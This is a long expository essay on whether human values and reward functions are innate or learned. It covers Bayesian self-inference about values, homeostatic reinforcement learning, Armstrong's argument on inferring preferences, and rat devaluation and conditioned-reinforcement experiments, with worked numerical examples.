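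Their example is escamoles, a Mexican dish. Someone tries it without knowing what it is, enjoys the taste, and concludes that escamoles are good. When she hears that they are ant larvae, she pictures them squirming, feels disgusted, and lowers her opinion. Then she hears that they are very healthy. She already believes that she values health, so her opinion rises without any new reward. Finally, she reflects that she has an automatic aversion to putting insects in her mouth. Since this aversion could explain her disgust, the disgust is weaker evidence about her values, and she partly reverses the downgrade.

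Wentworth and Lorell don't give numbers, but it is easy to supply some. Let G mean that escamoles are good by her own values. Bayes' rule says that

new odds of G = old odds × P(evidence if G) / P(evidence if not G)

Suppose she starts at even odds, and that the pieces of evidence are independent once G is settled.

| Evidence | Probability if G | Probability if not G | Odds of G afterwards | Probability of G |
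|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant taste | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.80 |
| Disgust, taken at face value | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.44 |
| Healthy | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.62 |
| Disgust, allowing for the aversion | 0.55 | 0.75 | 5.87 | 0.85 |

The last row replaces the second. Suppose that the aversion alone would trigger disgust half of the time. She avoids disgust only if neither cause produces it, so the probability of disgust is 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55 if G is true and 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 if G is false. These are close enough that the disgust is only weak evidence against escamoles. The odds of G become 4 × 2 × 0.55/0.75, or about 5.87, which is a probability of about 0.85, compared with 0.89 if the disgust is left out.

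This is called explaining away, and simple reward learning has no equivalent. If a stored value starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each reward, a reward of 1 from the taste raises it to 0.5, and a reward of −1 from the disgust then lowers it to −0.25. Finding out afterwards what caused the disgust would not change that value. The film viewer in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' model was also learning about her tastes, but she assumed that every reward reflected them.

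De Font-Reaulx gives a further reason for a similar view. He argues that a reward function has two roles: to supply a simple signal for learning and to set the agent's target. If innate reward did both, science and love would only be means to things like food and sex. If acquired goals did both, it would be hard to explain how anyone acquired the first one, because learning a goal already requires a target. He therefore separates the two roles and treats reward as a signal about a hidden quantity, which he calls basic value, much as light on the retina is a signal about distance. Pressing the button would then be like creating an optical illusion for oneself, and someone who understood that would have no reason to do it.

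### What would make the belief true?

The woman with the escamoles is doing something like inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) on herself. She infers a hidden valuation from data, although her data include her rewards as well as her behaviour. An observer who uses IRL on somebody else can be wrong because the other person has a reward function, which the observer may infer incorrectly. It is less clear what would make the woman's inference wrong. Her reward signal can't be the standard, because she sometimes overrules it.

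In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell argue that a person's values are whatever consistent valuation would most compactly summarise her reward signals. She can discover things about her values and be mistaken about them, just as readers can with Harry Potter, although he exists only in books and films. They accept that if no valuation summarises the signals well, her beliefs about her values are not about anything.

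This lets them distinguish a change in values from a change in beliefs about values. Pregnancy and ageing can alter a person's rewards for years. The best summary of those rewards then contains one valuation before the change and another after it, which means the person's values have changed. Someone may think he wants power by almost any means, then feel squeamish when he has to mistreat others to get it. If he would always have felt that way, he has learned something about values he already had. They treat a drug rush as neither kind of change, and compare it to half of a television screen turning blue, which viewers put down to a fault in the set.

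A commenter objected that this equates value with reward, citing the salt-starved rats. Salt goes from unpleasant to pleasant for them, but it seems more natural to say that they valued a healthy balance of salt all along. The reply was that a single valuation is correct if it summarises the rewards better than two separate valuations do. This is consistent, but it makes the result depend on what counts as part of the state, as with the songbird and its memory.

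The escamoles example is a bigger problem. A lifelong aversion to insects is about as regular as reward signals get, so a good summary of those signals would include both the aversion and some other valuation. But compactness doesn't show which of the two is "her values" and which is interference. The Bayesian calculation doesn't show it either, because it assumes from the start that the aversion is separate from her values.

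A reader of *We Don't Know Our Own Values* sharpened the difficulty by imagining a sadist who feels good whenever he hurts someone, but doesn't endorse it and avoids doing it. His pleasure is consistent evidence that he values hurting people, yet intuitively his refusal is better evidence of what he values. The reader suggested that he might value both hurting people and not hurting them, and trade the two off, but Wentworth and Lorell replied that this was not quite what they meant.

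Another commenter on *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* proposed an explanation that doesn't need hidden values. Two people can get the same rush from a drug, and one calls it awesome while the other says it is hacking her brain. The commenter thinks they differ in whether the thought of themselves taking the drug feels good. Similarly, the woman may dismiss her disgust because she likes to think of herself as an adventurous eater, and only then describe it as a reflex. Wentworth and Lorell's model can include rewards for thoughts about oneself, but then explaining away the disgust may result from what she finds rewarding rather than reveal it.

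De Font-Reaulx is more cautious about truth. He defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that drives motivation in proportion to its size. He imagines Kurt, who tries to be as holy as possible. Psychologists could explain everything Kurt does even if nothing were holy, and it is a further question whether anything makes his valuations accurate. De Font-Reaulx shows that ordinary value learning would converge on basic value if reward matched it on average. Learning would not converge on it if, for example, basic value depended on healthy eating but the reward signal was sweetness. But this presupposes that there is a correct answer, and the case for that is much weaker than the case that people reason about their values as if there were one.

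### A dull day's sailing

Suppose a man has read about sailing since he was a boy and is sure he will love it. When he finally goes out on a boat, he is bored.

On Sotala's account, his idea of sailing had a good feeling attached to it, which probably came from ideas like adventure and the sea. The boredom weakens that feeling, and because the feeling is attached to the concept, novels and posters about sailing should become somewhat less appealing too.

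Shard theory predicts a more uneven change. Before the dull day, reward had strengthened his habits of reading and daydreaming about boats, but never sailing itself. The dull day doesn't strengthen his tendency to step aboard, so at the harbour he may well choose to do something else. At home with a novel, the earlier rewards still influence him, and he might keep planning voyages that he never takes.

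If reward is evidence of what a person values, a boring first sailing trip changes his belief about whether he would love sailing. Suppose he was 90% sure that he would, and that the probability of a boring first trip was 0.2 if he was right and 0.8 if he was wrong. After the trip, his odds fall from 9:1 to 2.25:1, and his confidence to 69%. The next morning he learns that he had been coming down with flu, which would have made anything seem dull. The boredom was then about equally likely whether or not he would love sailing, so his confidence returns to roughly 90%, and he should want to try again although he has had no new reward.

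A simple value learner would need another trip to recover its estimate, unless its model of the world already included the effects of flu. An experimenter could test this by giving people a disappointing experience, then telling half of them about a hidden cause and recording what they say and what they choose next. Their choices might not match what they say. Wentworth and Lorell allow that the woman may still feel disgust after she has explained it away, and have to override it to eat.

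## The view that humans have no single reward function

A person may not have a single reward function, innate or acquired, because the same outcome can be rewarding one day and not the next. Flu can make sailing dull, and hunger can make stale bread delicious. Some researchers think people pursue goals rather than reward. Others suspect that the brain contains several reward functions, or doubt that anyone could infer a person's reward function from their behaviour. If they are right, the question of whether humans learn their reward function rests on a false premise.

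### The reward paradox

Animals don't receive points from nature the way players do from a video game, so their brains have to generate their own reward signals. Juechems and Summerfield call this "the reward paradox" in *Where does value come from?* (2019).

Barto argued that evolution built a critic into the brain. Juechems and Summerfield, both psychologists at Oxford, accept this for needs such as hunger and fatigue, but doubt that it fully explains what people value. For example, a hamburger is worth less to someone who is nervous before an exam, and even less to a committed vegetarian.

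They also point out that rewards in most models vanish once the agent receives them. In real life, food stays in the body as energy and wages stay in the bank, so each reward changes what the next one is worth. Laboratory experiments tend to hide this, because researchers usually end the session when a monkey is no longer thirsty enough to work for water.

Their alternative starts from the idea of a set point, a level that the body tries to maintain, as a thermostat maintains a temperature. An animal has several set points at once and acts to bring its current state closer to them, and reward measures its progress.

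### What a drink is worth

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, put this idea into a formula. They first define drive, D, as the distance between the body's current state and its set points:

D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here h₁ might be the amount of water in the body and h₂ the amount of energy, and the stars mark the set points. The exponents n and m control how much more a large shortage matters than a small one. The reward of an outcome is the fall in drive that it causes:

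reward = D before − D after

Suppose that n is 4 and m is 2. If water is the only thing out of balance, D is the square of the shortage. A drink that supplies 2 units of water then has these rewards:

| Shortage of water | D before | D after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 64 | 36 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The drink is worth three times as much to the animal 10 units short of water as to the one 4 units short. It is a punishment for an animal that needs no water. The threefold difference comes from the curve in the formula. If D were just the size of the shortage, the drink would be worth 2 to both thirsty animals.

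The reward for a drink also depends on the animal's other needs. If the animal that is short of 4 units of water is also short of 6 units of food, the drink lowers D only from 39.4 to 36.2, so its reward is 3.2 instead of 12. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence that needs do compete in this way; hunger, for example, inhibits sexual behaviour.

They also prove that an animal that maximises this reward keeps its body as close as possible to its set points. For any course of action that ends at the set points,

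total discounted reward = D at the start − (1 − γ) × total discounted drive afterwards

The animal can't change its starting point, so it can get more reward only by reducing its later drive. Suppose it is 4 units short of water and γ is 0.9. Drinking 2 units now and 2 at the next step brings 12 + 0.9 × 4 = 15.6. Waiting a step and then drinking all 4 brings 0.9 × 16 = 14.4. Without discounting, both plans would bring 16, so the animal would gain nothing by drinking sooner.

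The theory ties reward to bodily stability, which researchers can measure. It therefore has more content than the statement that animals seek reward, which is circular if "reward" means whatever animals seek. The theory also makes the risky prediction that a very large drink can be worth less than a moderate one because it overshoots the set point. In several earlier models, reward is the level of need multiplied by the amount, so a larger drink is always better.

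One experiment does not fit the basic formula. Thirsty animals learned to peck a key that put water in their mouths, but not one that sent the same amount straight to their stomachs. Both relieve thirst, so both should be rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin therefore propose that the brain estimates what a drink will do for the body from its taste and feel in the mouth. This would also explain the appeal of saccharin, which tastes nourishing but isn't. The proposal is plausible, but it makes reward depend on a prediction about the body as well as on what happens to it.

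The theory covers only rewards that correspond to something the body regulates. Keramati and Gutkin say that extending it to social rewards and novelty "remains a key challenge".

### Deciding to become a lawyer

Juechems and Summerfield address part of that challenge by suggesting that, as people learn, they form new set points for things like financial stability, moral worth or professional status.

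Juechems and Summerfield give the example of a school student choosing a career. Like Rigoli's chess player, she can't compare every possible future, so they think she first picks a goal, such as becoming a lawyer, and then reduces her distance from it. To get into law school she needs good exam results, which affects whether she goes out with her friends tonight.

Some economic behaviour looks like this. Taxi drivers tend to go home once they have earned a fixed amount, even on busy days when another hour would pay unusually well. Someone trying to earn the most per hour would instead work longer on busy days and stop early on slow ones.

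Juechems and colleagues also tested the idea with a virtual zoo. Participants chose between offers of lions and elephants, and their earnings depended on whichever animal they had fewer of, so a zoo with 2 lions and 6 elephants earned 2 units. Their choices depended about equally on what the zoo lacked and on how many animals were on offer. Activity in one region at the front of the brain tracked how much a choice restored the balance between the two animals, regardless of the total number of animals.

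This is good evidence that the brain can represent distance from a goal, but weak evidence that goals replace reward. The payment rule made balancing the zoo the way to earn money, so someone who cared only about money would also have balanced it. Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge that converting both animals into money limits what the study can show.

Juechems and Summerfield also accept that people do some things just because they are pleasant, such as eating dessert when they are full. Their larger difficulty is explaining where set points come from. The set point for water is presumably innate, but nobody is born wanting to be a lawyer. If people choose goals for the reward they bring, and reward is progress towards a goal, the explanation is circular. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that some goals begin as means to simpler ones, that others come from friends or advertising, and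 that the process is partly arbitrary, but they admit that they don't know how it works.

In *Unraveling the Mysteries of Motivation* (2020), the neuroscientist O'Reilly also puts goals at the centre of motivation, but argues that brain signals for things like food, water and social connection ultimately anchor every goal. He also thinks that people value things differently when they are choosing a goal and when they are pursuing one. Someone may put off her tax return for weeks, then find it isn't so bad once she has started. She may also keep watching a television series long after it stopped seeming worthwhile. She therefore has two value functions, but could have learned both from the same innate rewards.

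### How a goal can make a picture rewarding

In the laboratory, a goal can change what an outcome is worth within minutes. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, give the example of someone who orders chocolate ice cream and then notices that the cart also sells pistachio, which she prefers. The chocolate is as good as ever, but she has failed to get the best ice cream available. They model this as a mixture:

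reward = ω × (1 if the choice was the best available, otherwise 0) + (1 − ω) × points received

The weight ω (omega) sets how much reaching the goal matters compared with the points themselves.

Molinaro and Collins tested this against a rival theory, in which people value each outcome by where it falls between the worst and best outcomes in its set. Fifty participants learned about two sets of three symbols, worth about 14, 50 and 86 points in each set. The 50-point symbol was often the best choice on the screen in the first set, where it often appeared with only the 14-point symbol, but never in the second, where it always appeared with the 86-point symbol.

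Suppose ω is 0.5 and 100 points count as 1. The first middle symbol was the best available in half of its appearances, so its average reward is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. The second paid the same number of points but was never the best available, so its average reward is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

The participants behaved much as this predicts. When choosing between the two middle symbols, they picked the first 76% of the time. They also estimated its value at about 56 points, compared with 39 for the second. The rescaling theory predicts little or no difference between the two symbols. The same pattern appeared in a replication with 55 people and a control experiment with 50.

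The results were less decisive when Molinaro and Collins reanalysed three earlier data sets, with 935 participants in total. Their model fitted best in two, and the rescaling model did slightly better in the third. In the largest data set, when people chose between an option worth 2.5 points on average and one worth 0.75, they picked the more valuable option only 42% of the time. The option worth 0.75 had been the better one in its original pair.

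Their later work, *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2026), used outcomes with no prior value. Participants learned which of three keys to press for each of six pictures. In some blocks, a correct response earned a point. In others, it produced an abstract image that the experimenters had labelled as the goal a few seconds earlier. Participants could learn from these images, but not as well as from points.

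In the first of six experiments, with 54 students, accuracy fell as the number of different goal images in a block rose from one to four. Only one goal mattered on each trial, so the participants never had to remember the others. Molinaro and Collins think people try to keep all the goals in working memory, which leaves less room for learning the keys.

The second experiment, with 51 students, used eight geometric figures per block, four of which were goals. In some blocks, a single feature identified the goals; for example, they were all solid. In others, participants had to consider shape, colour and fill together. Participants were more accurate with the simple rule, by an estimated 3 to 13 percentage points, although both conditions had the same number of goals and showed them equally often. Molinaro and Collins conclude that people compress their goals into a simple reward function,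 such as "solid figures are good", which they can eventually apply without effort.

People also learned better in the conditions where they recognised goals faster. This fits the theory, but it is only a correlation, and people who had learned the keys well may have been quicker because they already expected to see the goal. The participants were all undergraduates, and the experimenters chose their goals for them.

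In one sense, these students learned a reward function in less than an hour. They came to treat solid figures as good, though neither evolution nor long experience had given them a reason to. But a defender of the innate view could reply that a goal image, like a point, only shows the students that they pressed the right key. They may have arrived already wanting to answer correctly, perhaps because they enjoy being competent. The experiments show how flexibly people can decide what counts as success, but not that they acquired a new reason to care about succeeding.

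### More than one learner

Butlin raises two doubts about the idea of a human reward function. The first is that people seem to have several systems for learning values. If these systems use different reward functions, no one has a single reward function.

Suppose a woman's habit system learns from sweetness, while her planning system aims at health. She leaves biscuits off her shopping list, then eats a colleague's. If each system has its own reward function, there may be no answer to which function is hers. But the conflict doesn't show that the rewards differ, because both systems might learn from the same reward, with her habits slower to adjust. Butlin therefore states the doubt about which function is hers as a conditional.

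His second doubt, for which he cites Juechems and Summerfield, is that reinforcement learning may be the wrong model for how people learn values and make choices. Everyday behaviour offers some support for this doubt. Once people have met their basic needs, they rarely pursue any one thing single-mindedly. They are often unsure what they want from life, and they act against values they sincerely profess. A conversation or a move to another country can change their convictions. Most people's ethics also consist largely of rules and ideals rather than scores for outcomes.

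None of this looks like the behaviour of a utility maximiser, an agent that always chooses whatever scores highest on a fixed scale. The brain may mostly reuse responses that have worked before, rather than being built to maximise anything, although mistakes could also explain the behaviour. Innate rewards may also offer little guidance to someone who is already safe and well fed.

This is a strong case against the idea that people maximise a fixed utility function, but human reward functions in Butlin's sense don't depend on that idea.

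### Three buttons

The mathematician Stuart Armstrong argues instead that people may have reward functions, but that their behaviour could not reveal them. He begins with a simple agent, H, that can press either of two buttons. H starts by pressing the first and switches buttons whenever an outsider presses a third button, X. After a fixed number of turns, H shuts off.

Suppose that H runs for ten turns and the outsider presses X once, after the sixth. H presses the first button six times and the second four times. All of these descriptions fit:

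| What H wants | How H behaves | Score | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| To press the first button | Rationally, until X overrides it | 6 | 10 |
| To press the second button | Under constraint, until X frees it | 4 | 10 |
| To press the first before X and the second after | Perfectly rationally | 10 | 10 |
| To avoid exactly those presses | Wrongly on every turn | −10 | 0 |
| Nothing | The same way whatever it wants | 0 | 0 |

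In the first description, X might be coercive brain surgery. In the second, it might free H from tiresome social obligations, and in the third, it might change which button gives H pleasure. Knowing H's complete program doesn't help anyone choose between these descriptions.

Armstrong calls the rule that turns a reward function into behaviour a planner. If p is a planner, R is a reward function and π is the observed policy, the pair (p, R) fits whenever p(R) = π. He then defines a reversed planner, −p, which does with any reward function what p would do with its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). It follows that

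−p(−R) = p(R) = π

For every explanation of an agent's behavior, there is therefore another in which the agent wants the opposite and always acts against what it wants. An animal that takes tokens and eats the food they bring might love food, or it might hate food and be very bad at avoiding it.

This ambiguity is worse than the one an observer faces when assuming that an agent is rational, because watching the agent in new circumstances can't remove it. The argument holds even if the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation.

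Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't identify the right one if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Reversing an explanation adds only two minus signs. A short program can also turn any explanation into a trivial one by working out what the agent does, then giving a reward of 1 to that action and 0 to all others. Such trivial explanations are therefore among the simplest in any reasonable programming language.

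A sensible explanation of a person is probably longer, since it has to include the details of her biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation would have to specify how much stronger. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible explanations are longer, but they don't prove it.

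Yet people judge one another's desires and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. In his original post, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* (2017), Armstrong asks why everyone is so sure that the social security effect is a bias and not an odd preference. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody could have learned them from observation alone.

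The post's argument shows that behaviour alone can't determine someone's reward function, which is a weaker claim than its opening words, "Humans have no values". Armstrong briefly sets aside the possibility that the brain's wiring could reveal more, noting that this would require extra assumptions. Butlin's definition of reward as whatever the brain uses to learn other values provides one. If eating makes an animal value the things that led to food, then food is a positive reward by definition, and the hypothesis that the animal secretly hates food is no longer an equally good explanation.

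### Adding more inputs

The same reply applies to the evidence from thirst and goals as to the songbird's memory of its tutor. The reward is still a function, but it has more inputs, so R(drink) becomes R(drink, thirst, hunger, goal). In the earlier example, the drink's value ranged from 36 to −4, but the same formula produced every number.

*Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024) includes the dynamics of the body in the agent's environment and then uses standard reinforcement learning. Juechems and Summerfield accept that this approach might work for hunger, but find it hard to regard a mood or a moral conviction as part of the external environment. Their objection seems to rely on a narrow sense of "environment". On Barto's account, the agent is only the part of the brain that learns from reward, so a mood could be external to it.

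The reply is therefore mathematically correct, and it is informative when researchers can measure the inputs separately and fix the function in advance. Ten levels of thirst and ten of hunger make 100 combinations. Keramati and Gutkin's formula gives the reward of a drink in all of them from just two set points and two exponents, so it could easily be wrong. It is wrong for very tasty food, which animals keep eating after they have had enough, and Keramati and Gutkin had to add a term to account for this. Molinaro and Collins's experiments are informative for a similar reason, since in the later ones the experimenters assigned the goals rather than guessing them from the participants' choices.

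The reply becomes unfalsifiable when the only evidence for an input is the choice it is supposed to explain. Suppose a woman turns down a hamburger. A defender of the single reward function can propose that she isn't hungry. If she is hungry, the defender can propose that she is nervous, and if she is calm, that she has begun to have doubts about eating meat. With enough inputs, a single reward function can fit anything she does. The extreme case is Armstrong and Mindermann's trivial function, which rewards whatever the agent does and would therefore fit even a falling stone.

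The case for a single reward function is therefore much stronger for thirst than for the choice of a career. An innate rule that rewarded progress towards whatever goals a person has would give everyone the same function, but it would not explain why the student wants to be a lawyer.

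## Does a learned goal outlast the reward that made it valuable?

Settling the case of the ten-year-old chess player would require ending both her progress and her father's interest, then seeing whether she kept playing. That would be hard to arrange with a child, but psychologists have long run a version of the experiment with rats.

### Working for a light

An experimenter repeatedly turns on a light and then gives a rat food. Later she stops the food and gives the rat a new lever that only turns on the light. Rats press this lever repeatedly, so psychologists call the light a conditioned reinforcer. In the version that *The amygdala* describes, a second lever does nothing, which lets the experimenter distinguish a rat that wants the light from one that just presses levers.

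The lever has to be new because rats form habits. When rats press a lever for food, their pressing depends largely on the food's value early in training and much less after long training, according to *What Is Learned in Pavlovian Conditioning in Crickets?*. A well-trained rat may be repeating an old response, but habit can't explain why a rat would learn a new response in order to see a light.

The rat might still expect the light to bring food and want it only for that reason. A devaluation test checks for this by making the food worthless to the rat before it first sees the lever. A rat that wanted the light only for the food should then have no reason to press the lever.

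### Spoiling the food

Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005) ran this test with sugar water in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation*. They paired a cue with the sugar water, then gave the rats sugar water together with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill and puts them off whatever they have just eaten. The rats still worked for the cue. Rigoli considers this proof that the cue had become valuable in itself.

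In *Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations*, Burke, Franz and colleagues (2007) found the same with 11 rats and flavoured sugar pellets. Some of the rats became ill after eating the pellets, and the others became ill on different days. The first group soon refused the pellets, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they worked for the cue. With so few animals, the researchers could have missed a moderate difference, although 12 more rats in a later part of the study gave the same result.

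Burke and colleagues also made a cue that predicted a particular flavour but not a better reward. They taught five rats that one light meant, say, banana pellets and that another meant grape. Then they played a new sound together with the grape light and delivered banana pellets. The light already predicted a food the rats liked just as much, so the sound added only information about flavour. The rats worked for this sound as much as for an ordinary cue. But in a related experiment by the same group, rats stopped working for such a sound completely once the food had been spoiled. Damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, also stopped rats from working for the sound, but not for an ordinary cue.

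A cue therefore seems to gain value in two ways. It can remind the rat of a particular food, which stops working when the food loses its appeal. It can also come to evoke a general positive feeling that doesn't depend on any particular food and so persists after that loss. Only this general feeling could be an acquired reward.

Rigoli finds a similar division in the psychologist Robert Rescorla's work on second-order conditioning. Animals first learned that a light predicted food, and then that a tone predicted the light, although food never followed the tone. After the food lost its value, the animals stopped responding to the light but still responded to the tone. Rigoli concludes that the tone had become an end in itself. This is weaker evidence than the lever experiments, because the animals only reacted when the tone sounded, and a dog can salivate at a tone without wanting to hear it.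 Rigoli acknowledges that nobody has tested whether animals would work to hear such a tone after the food lost its value.

An animal may also keep working for a food because it doesn't know the food has lost its value. In an experiment that Rigoli describes, Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food and then let one group eat until they were full. As long as pressing brought no food, the full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones. When pressing brought food again, the full rats stopped after a few trials. They had only eaten this food when hungry, so they had to learn from experience that it was worth less to them when they were full. Someone who saw only the first part of the test might have concluded that pressing had become an end in itself.

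This doesn't explain Burke and colleagues' result, since their rats met the pellets again after the first illness and came to refuse them. But an animal's knowledge that a food is bad may affect some of its actions but not others. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained thirsty rats to perform two different actions in sequence for sugar water, then made the sugar repellent. The rats had to taste it again before they cut back on the earlier action, but tasting it made no difference to the later one.

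### Three ways to value a token

The token from the earlier example has a value of 9 because food worth 10 follows it one step later. Suppose the food becomes worthless and the animal knows it. Whether the token keeps its value depends on how the animal computes that value.

A planner recalculates the token's value from what it leads to, so the value drops immediately to 0.9 × 0 = 0. A cacher uses a stored value, which it updates only when it gets a token and observes what follows. A collector has made the token a reward in itself, worth 9 whatever follows.

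The cacher's value follows the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a standard model of conditioning:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

Here α (alpha) is the learning rate. If α is 0.3 and the reward is now 0, the stored value falls by 30% with each token.

| Tokens since the food lost its value | Planner | Cacher | Collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | 0 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 2 | 0 | 4.4 | 9 |
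| 3 | 0 | 3.1 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.3 | 9 |

At the start of a test, only the planner has stopped valuing tokens. The cacher would even learn to press a new lever for them, because its stored value makes getting a token count as a good result. The experiments with sickness therefore show that rats aren't pure planners, without showing that they are collectors. A somewhat longer test might not show it either, because the cacher's value could fall slowly. If α were 0.01, that value would still be about 8.7 after three tokens and 3.3 after a hundred.

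This is a problem for Rigoli's argument, because the cacher's reward function hasn't changed. Its estimate is out of date, as the innate view would predict. Rigoli again answers by counting cached values as part of the reward function. In a footnote, Rigoli adds that cached learning is the only kind that could shape a reward function, because a planner learns which things lead to which, not how good an outcome is in itself.

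Counting the cacher's stored value as a reward is reasonable for a single decision, but it leaves out an important later difference between a cacher and a collector. Once chess stops bringing the player anything else, her love of the game will fade if she is a cacher but not if she is a collector.

### Rewards that behaviour does not reveal

Some acquired rewards would not show up in behaviour, however long the test. Reward shaping, the practice of giving a learner extra rewards for making progress, explains why. Shaping can go wrong if the learner pursues the extra rewards instead of the goal, like a dog that walks back and forth to collect biscuits.

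Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. The programmer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. For every step from a state s to the next state s′, the learner then receives an extra reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the token has a potential of 5 and everything else has a potential of 0. With γ at 0.9, reaching the token adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to the reward. Leaving it one step later subtracts 5, which is 4.5 when discounted back to the first step, so the learner gains nothing overall.

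The same cancellation happens along any route. If the route goes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted extras add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

provided that the potential is 0 at the end. This total depends only on where the learner starts, so it is the same for every plan, and the best plan stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, any other change could make the learner's behaviour worse in some environment. They trace well-known "bugs" in shaping to extra rewards that lack this form.

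Shaping also explains why an observer could not tell the animal that wants food from the one that wants tokens. The animal that wants food gets 0 for the token and 10 for food. Giving the food a potential of 10 adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the step from token to food and subtracts 10 from the step away from the food, which cancels the reward for the meal. The animal then gets 9 on its way from the token to the food and nothing for eating. As long as every token leads to food, nobody can tell from its behaviour whether the 9 is a reward for the token or for the step that follows.

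Once tokens stop leading to food, a collector who values them for their own sake still wants them, but someone who wanted them only to get food does not. A devaluation test is useful because it changes the animal's situation in a similar way. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) explains more generally why observing behaviour in more than one task leaves less doubt about a reward function.

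Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives extra, potential-based rewards with one that receives no extra rewards but starts with value estimates raised by the same potentials. It proves that the two make the same updates throughout learning and behave indistinguishably under a broad range of rules for choosing actions. An animal that gets a small reward for every bit of progress could therefore behave all its life exactly like one that merely started out optimistic, and only a study of their brains could tell them apart.

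This result doesn't cover the collector, which never recovers its 9. The only acquired rewards an experimenter can detect are those that can lead an animal to do something pointless by its original standards. These also matter most to the dispute, because if an acquired reward never changes what anyone does, it matters little whether we call it a reward or a value.

### What happens in the longer run

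When a cue keeps appearing without any innate reward, animals gradually stop working for it. Psychologists call this extinction, and Rigoli reports it as an established finding about conditioned reinforcement. Animals would keep working for a cue that had become a permanent reward, so extinction is good evidence that the cues in these experiments don't usually become permanent rewards.

But extinction doesn't seem to erase everything the animal has learned. A response that has died out in one cage can return in another, or in the same cage after a delay. In *Reward-Related Behavioral Paradigms for Addiction Research in the Mouse*, mice from a common laboratory strain stopped responding within about eight sessions after the reward ended. Three procedures for reinstating the response then produced about 7 to 10 responses out of a possible 30.

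A simple cacher could not do this without new learning, because its stored value would already be close to 0. Perhaps the animal learns that the cue brings nothing in this place at this time, and keeps the cue's old value for use elsewhere. Rigoli suggests that acquired rewards might survive extinction in this way, though he stresses that the question is open. A planner could also behave like this if its model included places and times, since it could then expect that food might be available again in a new cage.

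Rigoli cites evidence that people acquire their ethical values in childhood and adolescence and largely keep them as adults. We would expect this of collectors, but planners and cachers would also have stable values in a stable world, and most adults go on living among people who approve of roughly the same things as before. A cacher's values may also survive because it never tests them. Someone who was punished for lying as a child and has avoided it ever since never finds out what would happen if she lied now. Rigoli allows that radical changes in a person's life may alter her values, and the three learners should differ in those cases.

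The test is hard to run on people. For example, someone who loses interest in one thing money buys may still want money for the other things it buys, so their continued desire doesn't show that money has become an end in itself. If a token can buy either food or drink, each worth 10, then spoiling the food leaves the token's value at 9, even for a planner. B. F. Skinner thought that a cue paired with several kinds of reward, such as money, would become an especially strong reinforcer. According to Rigoli, experiments have given this idea modest support at best.

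### From disgust to desire

In the sickness experiments, a cue kept its value after the food had lost its value. But *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) reports a case where a cue's value changed overnight.

Researchers fitted 12 rats with tubes that delivered liquid straight into the mouth. When a sound played and one metal lever slid out of the wall, the rats received a salt solution three times as strong as seawater. A second lever predicted sugar water, and a third predicted nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

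The researchers then injected the rats with drugs that mimic a severe lack of sodium. The rats had almost certainly never experienced this before, since laboratory diets contain plenty of salt, as *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* points out. The next day, the salt lever appeared without any salt. Although salt that strong had always tasted disgusting to them, the rats approached the lever at once, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day.

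Suppose the salt lever had a learned value of −9. A cacher would have avoided the lever until it had tasted salt while in its new condition. An animal for which the lever had become a punishment in itself, the opposite of the collector, would have avoided it too. But a planner that knew salt was now worth 10 could have raised the lever's value to 0.9 × 10 = 9 immediately.

It is less obvious how the rats could have known this. Balleine's rats had to eat on a full stomach before they learned that food was worth less to them, and in several earlier studies rats did not work for salt until they had tasted it in a state of need. Robinson and Berridge argue that attraction to a cue works differently from decisions about what to do. In their account, the brain combines a memory of the salty taste with the body's present need, without consulting any memory of how good the taste used to be. They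 describe this with a formula, which for the salt lever alone comes to

present value = learned value + log κ

where κ (kappa) represents the state of the brain's motivational circuits. When κ is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the learned value stands. If the learned value is −2 and κ rises to 100, the present value is about −2 + 4.6 = 2.6.

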